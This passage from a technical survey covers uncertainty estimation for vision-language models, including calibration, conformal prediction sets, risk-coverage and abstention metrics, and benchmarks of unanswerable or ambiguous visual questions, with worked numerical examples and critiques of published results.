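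Platt scaling reached 0.04 in the study by Byun and colleagues, while the maps of Seifi and colleagues stayed above 0.10. This is probably because Byun and colleagues fitted and tested on questions from the same pool, whereas Seifi and colleagues tested one map separately on datasets of very different difficulty. The second test is closer to what happens when users ask questions the developers did not anticipate.

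Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026), in *MVC-Bench*, tested whether rankings of calibration approaches hold across datasets, using models that pick a label for a medical image and do not write answers. They ran more than 1,638 experiments with eight models on eye, tissue and chest images. They ranked seven approaches by ECE on the original dataset and again on a dataset from another source. Across 30 comparisons, the average rank correlation was −0.06, so the ranking on one dataset did not predict the ranking on the other. None of the 30 correlations was significantly positive, but this adds little evidence, because with seven approaches a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant. On the original datasets, the baseline with no extra calibration step most often had the lowest ECE.

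#### Training a model to state its confidence

A more ambitious approach changes the model itself. In the VL-Calibration method of Xiao and colleagues, the model describes the image and rates its confidence in the description, then reasons and rates its confidence in the reasoning. The harmonic mean combines the two ratings:

confidence = 2 × visual × reasoning / (visual + reasoning).

The lower rating has more influence on the result. A reasoning rating of 0.9 and a description rating of 0.3 give 0.45, whereas their ordinary average is 0.60.

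Reinforcement learning rewards right answers and penalizes the squared difference between the combined confidence and the outcome, as in the Brier score. The visual rating needs its own target, which has to be estimated because nobody has labelled which descriptions are right. The method hides 80% of the image patches, measures how much the model's token probabilities change, and compares that change with the token entropy of the description. A description counts as reliable if it depends strongly on the image and its token entropy is low.

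Across thirteen datasets, average ECE fell from 0.421 to 0.098 for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 0.401 to 0.071 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Average AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.76 for the 4B model and from 0.55 to 0.76 for the 8B model, so the training did more than lower the models' confidence. Accuracy also improved, which by itself would reduce overconfidence.

The untrained model's scores may exaggerate the gain from VL-Calibration. On Geo3K, the untrained 4B model is reported to have an accuracy of 51.4%, an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.773. At that accuracy, a model that was always fully confident would have an ECE of only 0.486. To reach 0.773, the model would need high confidence mainly on wrong answers and low confidence mainly on right ones, which would put its AUROC well below 0.5. The three numbers therefore probably do not describe the same set of answers. The comparison with the strongest competing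 method, which had an average ECE of 0.167 on the 4B model, is safer and still favours VL-Calibration.

Yang and colleagues then examined whether the trained model's confidence depends on what it has written. They replaced the image description in its reasoning with a different one and compared the probabilities it assigned to the possible confidence ratings. The probabilities barely changed in 82 to 90% of comparisons, compared with about 40% for the untrained model. When they hid part of the reasoning, confidence fell modestly, but it rose again when they hid all of it. They point out that a model can reach a low ECE by learning how often it is right at each level of difficulty, without checking any particular answer.

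Despite this result, the confidences carry some information about which answers will be wrong (AUROC 0.76), since the model still receives the image and the question. But the result is evidence against interpreting a low visual rating as a sign that the model has found a mistake in its description.

### How prediction sets work

Conformal prediction replaces the single confidence with a prediction set, built to contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The usual procedure for multiple-choice questions has four steps:

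1. The evaluator takes held-out questions with known answers and computes a score for the right option of each. A simple score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to that option. Suppose nine questions give 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.92.
2. The evaluator chooses an acceptable miss rate α, say 0.2, and finds the threshold. With n held-out questions, this is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Here k is 8 and the threshold is 0.70.
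3. For a new question, the set contains every option with a score of at most 0.70, which means a probability of at least 0.30. If the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.45, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.08, the set is A and B. If it gives A 0.90, the set is A alone.
4. On a test set, the evaluator records the inclusion rate (the share of sets that contain the right answer) and the average set size.

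The guarantee holds if the new question comes from the same source as the held-out ones. The score of its right option is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so the chance that it is among the eight lowest is at least 8/10. Formally, the questions must be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. The method also assumes that one of the options is right.

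The guarantee applies to the average over all questions, so an inclusion rate of 90% can combine 95% on the easy four-fifths of a dataset with 70% on the hard fifth. The guarantee also holds for any score, however poor. With random numbers in place of probabilities, a 90% target would produce sets containing about 90% of the options. The inclusion rate therefore checks that the procedure works, and the set size measures how informative the scores are.

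Sampling makes it possible to build prediction sets for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. Ye and Wei (2025), in *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models*, drew 36 answers per question from eight VLMs and used the frequency of each option as its probability. With α set to 0.2, the average miss rate was about 19% on ScienceQA and 16 to 18% on MMMU. However, they discarded questions for which none of the 36 answers was right, which a deployed system cannot do because it does not know the correct answers. If that removed 15% of the questions, a miss rate of 19% on the rest would mean 31% overall.

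### Do larger models know better what they do not know?

Kostumov and colleagues applied conformal prediction to VLMs in 2024, mainly to study how uncertainty relates to accuracy and model size. In a larger study, Azad and colleagues used half of each of six multiple-choice datasets to set thresholds for prediction sets intended to include the correct answer 90% of the time, and tested on the other half. They concluded that bigger models "know better what they do not know".

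Of their 18 models, 16 provided token probabilities. The researchers asked the other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, to write a likelihood for each option, and also tested this method on GPT-4o mini. The results from written likelihoods are best set aside, because Claude Haiku 4.5's published accuracy is 73% on all six datasets and GPT-4o mini's is 62% on all six. With token probabilities, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 24% to 72%.

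They compared three scoring functions. The least ambiguous classifier (LAC) uses the score 1 − p described above. Adaptive prediction sets (APS) add up the probabilities of all options at least as likely as the option being scored. For options with probabilities 0.45, 0.32, 0.15 and 0.08, the APS scores are 0.45, 0.77, 0.92 and 1.00. The paper defines the margin score as the difference between the two highest probabilities. This gives every option of a question the same score, so each set would contain all the options or none. The published set sizes show that the code used a different formula, presumably the highest probability minus each option's own.

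LAC produced the smallest sets for most models, but set sizes are hard to compare when inclusion rates differ. For InternVL3-8B on ScienceQA, LAC sets averaged 1.0 options with an inclusion rate of 92.2%, while APS sets averaged 2.8 options with a rate of 98.8%, well above the 90% target. In theory, if no two scores are equal, the expected rate can exceed the target by at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples. An excess of nearly nine points suggests many ties or a departure from the standard procedure.

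As for model size, the main evidence is that set size falls as accuracy rises, with a correlation of about −0.75, and that larger models are more accurate. But set size has to fall with accuracy even if a model has no idea which of its answers are wrong. Suppose the model's first choice is right with probability a, and when it is wrong, the other K − 1 options are equally likely. To reach 90% inclusion, it needs an average of

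1 + (0.9 − a)(K − 1)/(1 − a)

options. With four options, that is 3.25 at an accuracy of 60%, 2.5 at 80% and 1 at 90%. With ten options and 60%, it is 7.75. The sets shrink because the model knows more answers, and they grow because the question lists more options. Neither has anything to do with knowing its own limits.

A fairer test compares models of similar accuracy on the same questions. These are averages over the six datasets and three scoring functions:

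| Model | Parameters (billion) | Accuracy | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 8 | 56.8% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 | 55.5% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 | 54.3% | 4.1 |
| InternVL3 | 2 | 51.1% | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 49.9% | 4.4 |
| Pixtral | 12 | 48.5% | 4.1 |
| Molmo | 7 | 48.3% | 4.2 |

Larger models do not have visibly smaller prediction sets here. InternVL3-8B has smaller sets than a model nine times as large, and the 2-billion-parameter version matches models with 12, 27 and 72 billion. Within a family, the larger model usually has smaller sets, but there are exceptions. On MMMU, LLaVA-1.5's sets grew from 3.7 options at 7 billion parameters to 3.9 at 13 billion, while its accuracy fell slightly. Qwen2.5-VL's sets grew from 3.3 options at 3 billion to 3.5 at 72 billion, although its accuracy rose from 40.6% to 52.9%. Part of the growth in Qwen2.5-VL's sets reflects a higher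 inclusion rate, and with LAC alone they shrank from 3.1 to 3.0.

Some prediction sets were also too large to be informative. On MMMU-Pro, LLaVA-1.5-7B's sets contained the correct answer 91% of the time, but they included an average of 9.1 of up to ten options, so choosing the same number of options at random would have worked as well.

Azad and colleagues offer the entropy of the option probabilities as further support and treat lower values as better. Low entropy only means that the model puts most of the probability on a few options, whether or not they are correct. Llama 4 Scout had an average entropy of 0.105 on MMMU-Pro, which is close to certainty, but got 66% of the questions wrong.

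Other studies give mixed results on whether larger models estimate their uncertainty better. In the medical tests by Byun and colleagues, Qwen3-VL was overconfident by 30 points at both 2 and 32 billion parameters, because its confidence rose along with its accuracy. Seifi and colleagues found that the average AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.66 for 2-billion-parameter models to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion, while that of kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. Larger models may well be better at judging whether an answer is correct when asked, but the results from prediction sets do not establish this.

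The guarantee weakens when the test questions differ from those used to set the thresholds. Azad and colleagues set APS thresholds on one dataset, tested them on another, and reported an average inclusion rate of 92.8%, above the 90% target. APS tends to include too many answers, which raises this average. But with thresholds from MMMU-Pro, the rate was only 83% on both MMMU and the medical questions of WorldMedQAV.

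## Measuring how well a model abstains

A prediction set can include several possible answers when the model is uncertain. A system that must give one answer or none instead uses a confidence cutoff, answering when its confidence is high enough and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The two are informative only together, because any system can get its risk close to zero by answering almost nothing.

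### The risk-coverage curve

Lowering the cutoff one step at a time on the ten invented answers gives ten pairs of coverage and risk.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Wrong answers accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.92 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.88 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.29 |
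| 0.65 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.40 |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Cov@r is the largest coverage at which risk is no higher than r, so Cov@20% is 0.5 here. Risk is above 20% at coverages of 0.3 and 0.4, but falls back within the limit at 0.5 because two right answers follow the wrong one.

Such jumps make Cov@r sensitive to single answers. With a tolerance of 19% instead of 20%, coverage would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The problem is worst at low tolerances. A tolerance of 1% allows only one error per 100 answers, so on a dataset of 200 questions the result depends on where the first two or three errors rank by confidence.

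Tied scores matter too, because a cutoff cannot separate them. Verbal abstention allows only two options, which are to keep every answer or to keep only those the model did not decline to give. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, the average Cov@20% of verbal abstention was at or near zero on MMMU, on MM-Vet and on both sets of long answers, because too many of the remaining answers were wrong. Lowering the risk from 40% to 25% does not by itself raise Cov@r if the tolerance is 20%.

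### Summing up the curve in one number

To avoid choosing a tolerance, many papers report the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the usual formula for N answers sorted from most to least confident:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N,

where R_k is the risk when the system accepts the first k answers. Lower is better. For the ten answers it is 0.25, compared with 0.11 for a perfect order and 0.40 on average for a random one. If several answers have the same score, *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses the risk expected when their order is random, so that the result does not depend on how a program happens to sort them.

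The formula gives confident errors a great deal of weight. A wrong answer in position j raises every R_k from there on, and contributes

(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N) / N.

Answer 3 contributes 0.143, more than half of the total, while answer 10 contributes 0.01. If the judge had marked answer 3 right, AURC would have been 0.11 instead of 0.25.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, showed that AURC can therefore improve when accuracy and ranking both get worse. A small invented case has the same effect:

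| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the wrong answers among ten | 1 and 10 | 4, 5 and 7 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.24 |

This also happened with real data when Traub and colleagues compared two scores on the image dataset CIFAR-10. The one with lower accuracy and poorer ranking had the better AURC. The better system made 446 errors, but a handful of very confident ones worsened its AURC. The images behind those confident errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC is especially vulnerable to the marking errors that affect VQA.

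Their repair changes what the curve plots. Instead of dividing the accepted errors by the number of accepted answers, they divide by the number of all answers. The area under this new curve, AUGRC, follows directly from AUROC and the accuracy a:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)²/2.

For the ten answers, this is 0.292 × 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.15. It is the chance that a random answer is wrong and still gets accepted when the coverage is also chosen at random. System A has an AUGRC of 0.10 and System B 0.155, so the order is now the expected one. (Traub and colleagues also describe AUGRC as the chance that two random answers are both wrong, or that one is wrong and has the higher confidence. The formula gives half of that chance, which is why AUGRC cannot exceed 0.5.)

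The choice between the two metrics affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 scores for image classifiers on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. Both rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the test images, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance.

An older correction subtracts the AURC of a perfect ordering to isolate ranking quality, but the result still partly depends on accuracy. On ten answers, a random score has an excess AURC of 0.29 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%, so a useless score appears to improve as the questions get easier.

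AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods, but it still averages over coverages that no user would choose. The most confident errors matter a lot to someone who can tolerate only 1% risk, and System B is safer if only the top three questions are answered. In that case it is simpler to report the risk at the intended coverage. None of these area metrics accounts for how serious an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have identical risk-coverage curves even though one makes more serious errors.

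### Putting a price on wrong answers

Saying how bad an error is may be easier than naming a tolerable risk. Effective reliability, which Whitehead and colleagues proposed for VQA, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −c for a wrong answer, and averages over all questions. On the ten answers with c = 1, answering everything scores (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2. The best cutoffs score 0.3, for example by accepting five answers, four of them right. With c = 10, the best choice is to accept only the first two answers, which scores 0.2, while answering everything scores −3.4. For any c, abstaining on exactly the questions the model would get wrong scores the model's accuracy, here 0.6, and never answering scores 0.

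The penalty implies a cutoff on the probability p that an answer is right. Answering is worthwhile if p − c(1 − p) is positive, which means

p > c/(1 + c).

The confidence cutoff is 50% for c = 1, 91% for c = 10 and 99% for c = 100. A developer could use these values directly if the model's confidences were well calibrated. The confidences in the example are too high, so with c = 10 the 91% cutoff would also accept answer 3, which has a confidence of 0.92, and effective reliability would drop from 0.2 to −0.8. Abstention therefore depends on both ranking and calibration when the cutoff is calculated from c, but only on ranking when the cutoff is fitted to data.

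When VQA accuracy gives partial credit, Whitehead and colleagues penalize only answers that match none of the ten people's answers. An answer with a credit of 0.3 thus adds 0.3 to effective reliability but counts as 0.7 of an error in the risk, so giving it can improve effective reliability while worsening the risk.

### What trained selectors have achieved

Whitehead and colleagues introduced this way of testing VQA models in 2022, when models mostly chose from a fixed list of answers. CLIP-ViL, the most accurate of the four models they tested, had an accuracy of 70% on VQAv2. If it abstained whenever the probability of its top answer was too low, it could answer only 6.8% of the questions at a risk of 1%. ViLBERT, a less accurate model, could answer 7.5%.

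A selector can be a probe trained to predict how much credit an answer will get from the model's internal representations of the image, question and answer. One trained on 86,000 questions raised CLIP-ViL's coverage at 1% risk to 15.6%. It made almost no difference at 20% risk (82.7% against 82.3%), so it helped mainly in separating right from wrong among the most confident answers. In a separate comparison, selectors given only the image or only the question had almost no coverage at 1% risk.

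With a penalty of c = 100 for a wrong answer, CLIP-ViL had an effective reliability of −21.6 if it answered everything, 0.03 if it used its own probabilities to decide when to abstain, and 0.08 if it used the selector. Wrong reference answers could account for much of the penalty at this setting, so the researchers checked the penalized answers by hand. Most were indeed wrong, and removing the unfair penalties did not change the order of the methods.

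Dancette, Whitehead and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers*, improved how the selector is trained. They split the training data into ten parts, trained ten models that each left out one part, and labelled each question by how well the model trained without it answered. A model has often memorized its own training questions, so its performance on them is a poor guide to which questions are hard. Coverage at 1% risk rose to 32.9%, about twice the previous best. Most of that gain came from a stronger VQA model, OFA-Large, which already reached 30.9% with an ordinary selector. With CLIP-ViL, the new training raised coverage from 15.8% to 18.4%.

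More recent selectors work with VLMs that write free text. Mushtaq, Fabian and colleagues (2025), in *HARMONY*, trained a network with 113 million parameters that reads the question and answer, the probability of each answer token and the hidden states from one layer of the VLM. These are results for LLaVA-13B, where the first selector uses only hidden states and the second only the text and its token probabilities:

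| Dataset and metric | Hidden states | Text and probabilities | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, Cov@10% | 50.6% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| A-OKVQA, Cov@20% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 92.2% |
| A-OKVQA, effective reliability (c = 1) | 0.532 | 0.537 | 0.559 |
| VizWiz, Cov@10% | 11.9% | 8.9% | 20.2% |
| VizWiz, Cov@20% | 37.8% | 29.1% | 41.1% |
| VizWiz, effective reliability (c = 1) | 0.235 | 0.191 | 0.247 |

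The advantage on VizWiz looks large at 10% risk but small in effective reliability. With a penalty of 1, effective reliability rewards answering whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong, so it hardly tests the most confident answers. With InstructBLIP on VizWiz, HARMONY was no better than the selector that used hidden states (both had 9.2% coverage at 10% risk).

On A-OKVQA, HARMONY needed about 2,000 labelled answers to match the average token probability, which needs none, and about 6,000 to outperform the other selectors. Its AUROC fell as the researchers mixed in more questions from another dataset, OK-VQA, but stayed higher than the alternatives'.

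### How much coverage the model's accuracy allows

A coverage of 50% may mean that the score is poor or that the model gives too few right answers. To tell these apart, suppose that a perfect score puts every right answer ahead of every wrong one. Out of n questions, the system accepts all an right answers and then adds w wrong ones until the risk reaches r:

w/(an + w) = r, so w = anr/(1 − r).

The total is an + w = an/(1 − r), and the highest possible coverage is therefore

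ceiling = a/(1 − r), or 1 if that is smaller.

In the ten-answer example, the ceiling at 20% risk is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The system can only accept whole answers, so the actual limit is 0.7. The score reached 0.5.

Partial credit lowers the best possible coverage at low risk. For CLIP-ViL at 1% risk, the formula gives a maximum of 70.7%, but Whitehead and colleagues report 65.7%, because even a perfect selector soon has to accept answers that are only partly right. At 10% and 20% risk, their values match the formula. Their selector reached 15.6% coverage at 1% risk, far below either maximum.

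Seifi and colleagues used the formula to judge methods that need no training. These are averages over their twelve VLMs at 20% risk:

| Answers | Accuracy | Best method | Cov@20% | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0% | Kernel language entropy | 0.51 | 0.78 | 66% |
| One sentence | 68.7% | P(true) | 0.65 | 0.86 | 76% |
| Long | 55.6% | P(true) | 0.36 | 0.70 | 52% |

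Even with an allowed error rate of 20%, the best methods fell short of the achievable coverage by a quarter to a half, and Seifi and colleagues conclude that none is ready for safety-critical use. The coverage ceiling for short answers is slightly too high because it was calculated from the average accuracy across three datasets. On ScienceQA, the formula gives a value above 1, which must be capped at 1. Averaging the three datasets' separate ceilings gives about 0.76. Average coverage also obscures large differences between datasets, since kernel language entropy covered about 95% of ScienceQA, 49% of MM-Vet and 8% of MMMU.

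The share of the ceiling that a system reaches depends on the model's accuracy as well as on the score. Suppose a score ranks 60% of the wrong answers below all the right ones but does not distinguish the other 40% from right ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. If the model's accuracy is 70%, then for every 100 questions, the 70 right answers are mixed with 12 wrong ones at the top of the ranking. The risk among these 82 answers is 15%, so at a 20% risk limit the system can accept all of them and a few more, and it reaches the ceiling. If the accuracy is 50%, the top group has 50 right and 20 wrong answers. Its risk is 29%, no cutoff can reduce it, and coverage at 20% risk is close to zero.

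This helps explain a result of Seifi and colleagues. Averaging three methods for each model, they found a Cov@20% of 0.20 for Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.61 for InternVL3.5-38B. The larger model's ceiling is about 1.4 times as high, and the average AUROC of the three methods was similar (0.67 and 0.71). Yet the smaller model reached a third of its ceiling and the larger one about 70%. They rightly attribute the range in coverage largely to accuracy, but accuracy affects coverage by much more than the difference in ceilings. As with AUROC, it is safest to compare scores on the same model's answers.

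### Fixing the cutoff in advance

To compute Cov@r, the evaluator looks at the test answers and picks the best cutoff, which is impossible for questions that users have yet to ask. In the ten-answer example, a cutoff of 0.85 accepts five answers, one of which is wrong. Even if 30% of answers above that cutoff were wrong in the long run, a sample of five would contain at most one error 53% of the time.

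The remedy is to choose the cutoff on separate questions and then report the risk and coverage it produces on the test set. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026), which applies abstention to single claims in a VLM's response, also allows for chance by accepting a cutoff only if an upper confidence bound on the risk is below the target. A low target requires many accepted answers. To be 95% sure that the risk of one cutoff is at most 20%, 14 accepted answers without an error are enough, but a target of 1% requires 299. If the evaluator tries 50 cutoffs and divides the 5% chance of wrongly accepting a cutoff equally among them, the numbers rise to 31 and 688.

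As with prediction sets, the guarantee holds only if the new questions come from the same source. Cutoffs carry over well within VQAv2. When Dancette and colleagues set a cutoff for OFA-Large on validation questions with a target risk of 1%, the risk on the test questions was 0.99%. They then mixed in questions from AdVQA, which use the same kind of photos but were written to make VQA models fail. When these made up 10% of the questions, the risk rose to 1.47%. The published figures imply that the system answered roughly 7% of the AdVQA questions and got about a fifth to a quarter of those wrong.

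That is enough to ruin a model's score when errors carry a high penalty. The table shows effective reliability at c = 100 for two models that both use the improved selector, with cutoffs chosen using only VQAv2.

| Share of AdVQA questions | OFA-Large | CLIP-ViL |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.188 | 0.097 |
| 10% | 0.103 | 0.071 |
| 33% | −0.129 | 0.034 |
| 50% | −0.295 | −0.000 |
| 67% | −0.445 | −0.009 |

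When a third or more of the questions come from AdVQA, OFA-Large would have done better by never answering. CLIP-ViL is less accurate and does worse on VQAv2, but it loses much less on these mixtures. Cov@r does not show this reversal. With a third of the questions from AdVQA and a cutoff chosen in hindsight, OFA-Large can answer 9.4% of the questions at 1% risk, compared with 7.1% for CLIP-ViL.

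A cutoff can also be too strict for new data. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) took cutoffs set on one text-only dataset and applied them to another. With a cutoff from the difficult multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, two of its models answered no questions on the easier ARC Challenge. Answering no questions keeps the risk low, so a test of transfer has to report coverage as well. In video question answering, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that cutoffs on a VLM's confidence controlled errors on ordinary questions, but the confidence fell too little when the evidence got worse.

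Seifi and colleagues ran a milder test of whether one cutoff can serve several kinds of question. For each pair of model and method, they chose the cutoff that correctly classified the most answers as right or wrong in the pooled sample used for their calibration maps. They then applied that cutoff unchanged to every dataset. The table gives the percentage of answers classified correctly. Its second column gives the models' accuracy, which is also the score of a rule that never flags an answer as wrong.

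| Dataset | Never flagging | P(true) | Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | Kernel language entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 84.9 | 64.3 | 85.7 | 85.2 |
| MMMU | 45.8 | 66.6 | 56.1 | 58.5 |
| MM-Vet | 55.4 | 62.0 | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| FSVQA | 68.7 | 71.0 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| MM-Vet, long answers | 54.6 | 68.3 | 59.0 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 56.6 | 67.6 | 58.3 | 68.3 |

P(true) ranked the answers on ScienceQA well, with an AUROC of 0.77, but did 20.6 points worse than never flagging. At the shared cutoff, it must have flagged at least a quarter of the right answers. Both entropy scores did worse than never flagging on FSVQA, though not on ScienceQA. Evidently, a score can have a good AUROC on each dataset without being on the same scale across them.

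A cutoff chosen on the pooled sample can also suit an individual dataset badly. With verbal abstention, InternVL2-2B scored only 15.9% on ScienceQA, probably because it did so badly on the other datasets that the best rule for the pooled sample was to flag every answer. Seifi and colleagues instead attribute the score to small, older models rarely abstaining. But InternVL2-2B answers more than 80% of the ScienceQA questions correctly, so it would have scored over 80% if none of its answers had been flagged.

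Because the pooled sample contains questions from every test dataset, these results are probably better than a user would get on unfamiliar questions. A harder test would set the cutoff on all datasets but one, apply it to the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. This test needs only the stored scores and marks, not new model runs.

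## Testing with unanswerable, ambiguous and altered questions

In most VQA test sets, every question has a right answer, and multiple-choice sets list it among the options. But users sometimes photograph the wrong side of a package, or ask about "the sign" when the picture shows three. Fazla and colleagues note that in clinical practice, too, a question may be ambiguous or its correct answer may be missing from the options. A good AUROC on an ordinary test set doesn't show that the uncertainty score rises in such cases, because the set contains hardly any of them.

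### Wrong answers and unclear inputs

Researchers use uncertainty scores to predict wrong answers and to detect unclear inputs, often without separating the two tasks. The tasks overlap because unclear inputs cause errors, but a score can be excellent for one and mediocre for the other.

Suppose a VLM answers questions about 100 sharp and 100 blurred photos, and answers wrongly for 20 of the sharp photos and 50 of the blurred ones. Score A is high for every blurred photo and low for every sharp one, while score B is high for every wrong answer and low for every right one.

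| | AUROC, blurred against sharp | AUROC, wrong against right |
|---|---|---|
| Score A | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Score B | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Score A suits an app that prompts users to retake bad photos, but it doesn't help with the 20 errors on sharp photos. Score B suits a system that shows or withholds answers.

Refusals widen the difference between predicting errors and detecting unclear inputs. If a model replies that a photo is too blurred to read, and it is, the reply is correct. The uncertainty score should then be low if it is meant to predict errors but high if it is meant to detect unclear inputs, so no single score can do both.

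### Datasets of unanswerable questions

*UNK-VQA* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) altered VQAv2 questions or their photos in five ways. It swapped a noun for a related one ("bridge" became "tunnel"), negated the question, replaced the photo with a similar one, blacked out the relevant object, or covered that object with another part of the photo. At least three crowd workers then judged whether each of the 10,000 resulting question-photo pairs was still answerable. Many were, and 35.7% of those kept their original answer, so an evaluator can't assume that an alteration makes a question unanswerable.

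MM-UPD, from *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), consists of multiple-choice questions altered to be unsolvable. In 820 of them the correct option is missing, in 919 the options come from another question, and in 356 the image comes from another question. The main measure, dual accuracy, gives credit only if the model answers the original question correctly and declines the altered one, so a model that always declines scores zero.

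The models in that study are old, but the results show how much accuracy can depend on the prompt. LLaVA-1.5-13B had a dual accuracy of 0.6% on questions without the right option, and adding "None of the above" to the options raised it to 38.8%. For LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the same change lowered dual accuracy from 53.2% to 29.9%.

*Certainly Uncertain* (Chandu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the largest of these datasets, with 178,000 questions in pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable. For some pairs, software erased an object from the photo and filled in the gap. For the others, GPT-4 wrote both questions from a caption. The unanswerable questions need knowledge from outside the image, are too complex, ask about a missing object or about the past or future, or are ambiguous. When the researchers tested models on UNK-VQA, they left out its ambiguous questions because a model could answer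 those by listing every possibility, so the right response to an ambiguous question is debatable.

They also proposed a metric, confidence-weighted accuracy, in which a right answer earns its confidence c and a wrong one loses c. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected score is

pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c.

For any p above 0.5, the model scores best by reporting complete certainty. The metric therefore rewards overconfidence, for example when an answer is only 60% likely to be right. The Brier score would penalize this overconfidence.

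### How VLM-UQBench sorts unclear questions

VLM-UQBench sorts unclear inputs by whether the problem lies in the image, in the question or in the fit between them. Its core comes from VizWiz. For an earlier project, five crowd workers per question had marked the reasons why people's answers differed, and Wang and colleagues turned these votes into four sets:

| Set | Items | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
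| Clean | 150 | At most one vote for a poor image, and at most two for any problem with the question |
| Image | 150 | At least four votes for a poor image, and at most two for any problem with the question |
| Text | 150 | At most one vote for a poor image, and at least three for an invalid or subjective question |
| Cross-modal | 122 | Five votes for an ambiguous question, or five for an answer that is not in the image |

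Three experts removed mislabelled items. The cross-modal set is smaller because 28 of its 150 entries were duplicates. Of the remaining 122, 113 are ambiguous questions. A question classed as "clean" is not necessarily answerable. In a separate sample of 300 VizWiz questions that met the rule for clean items, 21.4% of the crowd's answers were "unanswerable".

Nine VLMs answered these questions, among them Gemma 4 12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and three Gemini models. Each gave one answer at temperature 0 and ten at 0.7, and the scores used only the first 20 tokens of each answer. AUROC here measures how well a score separates unclear items from clean ones, whether or not the answers are right. For semantic entropy, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on the text set, from 0.67 to 0.87 on the image set and from 0.66 to 0.81 on the cross-modal set, which was the hardest for eight of the nine models. Because the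 sets are small, each value has a margin of error of 0.04 to 0.07.

### How often the score rises after an edit

Blurred photos differ from sharp ones in other ways too, so Wang and colleagues also edited clean image-question pairs from VizWiz, VQAv2 and CLEVR and compared each edited pair with its original. Seven of the 15 kinds of edit degrade the image, for example with blur, noise or black pixels. Five change the question through typos, dropped words, shuffled phrases, or GPT-4o rewrites that make it subjective or invalid. The other three weaken the match between image and question, for example by hiding the region the question is about.

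The uncertainty reflection rate (URR) is the share of pairs in which the score is higher after the edit. One might expect a rate of 0.5 for an edit with no effect, but ties count as no rise. If the sampled answers all agree both before and after, a score that measures their disagreement stays the same. With a share t of ties and no effect, the remaining pairs split evenly, and

URR = (1 − t)/2.

Ties in 10% of pairs give 0.45, and ties in 30% give 0.35.

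Wang and colleagues measured this sampling noise by splitting the ten answers to each unedited input into two halves and counting how often the second half had the higher score. The rate was 0.45 to 0.48 for the four main models, but it ranged from 0.35 to 0.52 on individual sets of questions. So a URR of 0.45 can be a real rise on one dataset and noise on another.

Five answers give a coarser score than ten, so the halves may not be a fair reference. The researchers repeated the check with two full sets of ten answers to each unedited input. The table counts combinations of model, dataset and kind of edit in which URR was clearly above the noise, averaged over three scores that compare sampled answers. The last column counts only combinations in which URR was above the noise whichever set came first.

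| What the edit changes | Combinations | Above noise (halves) | Above noise (full sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 168 | 117 | 95 |
| Question | 120 | 61 | 51 |
| Fit between them | 40 | 16 | 7 |

Two control experiments help interpret these numbers. The first used harmless edits, such as a thin crop or a paraphrase. URR stayed within 0.02 of the noise, so the scores do not rise with every edit. The second counted ties as half. URR was then between 0.62 and 0.71 for the damaging image and question edits, so the score still did not rise in many pairs.

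The second control tested the effect of ambiguity. For a CLEVR scene with a metal cube and a metal sphere, the question "What shape is the yellow metal object?" became "What shape is the metal object?", which has two right answers. For both Gemma 4 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such edits raised URR by 0.28 more than edits that kept the answer unique. Scores based on sampling evidently respond to real ambiguity. They may have responded weakly to GPT-4o's rewrites because many of those rewrites, which nobody checked by hand, were not very ambiguous.

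### How far the rise tracks new errors

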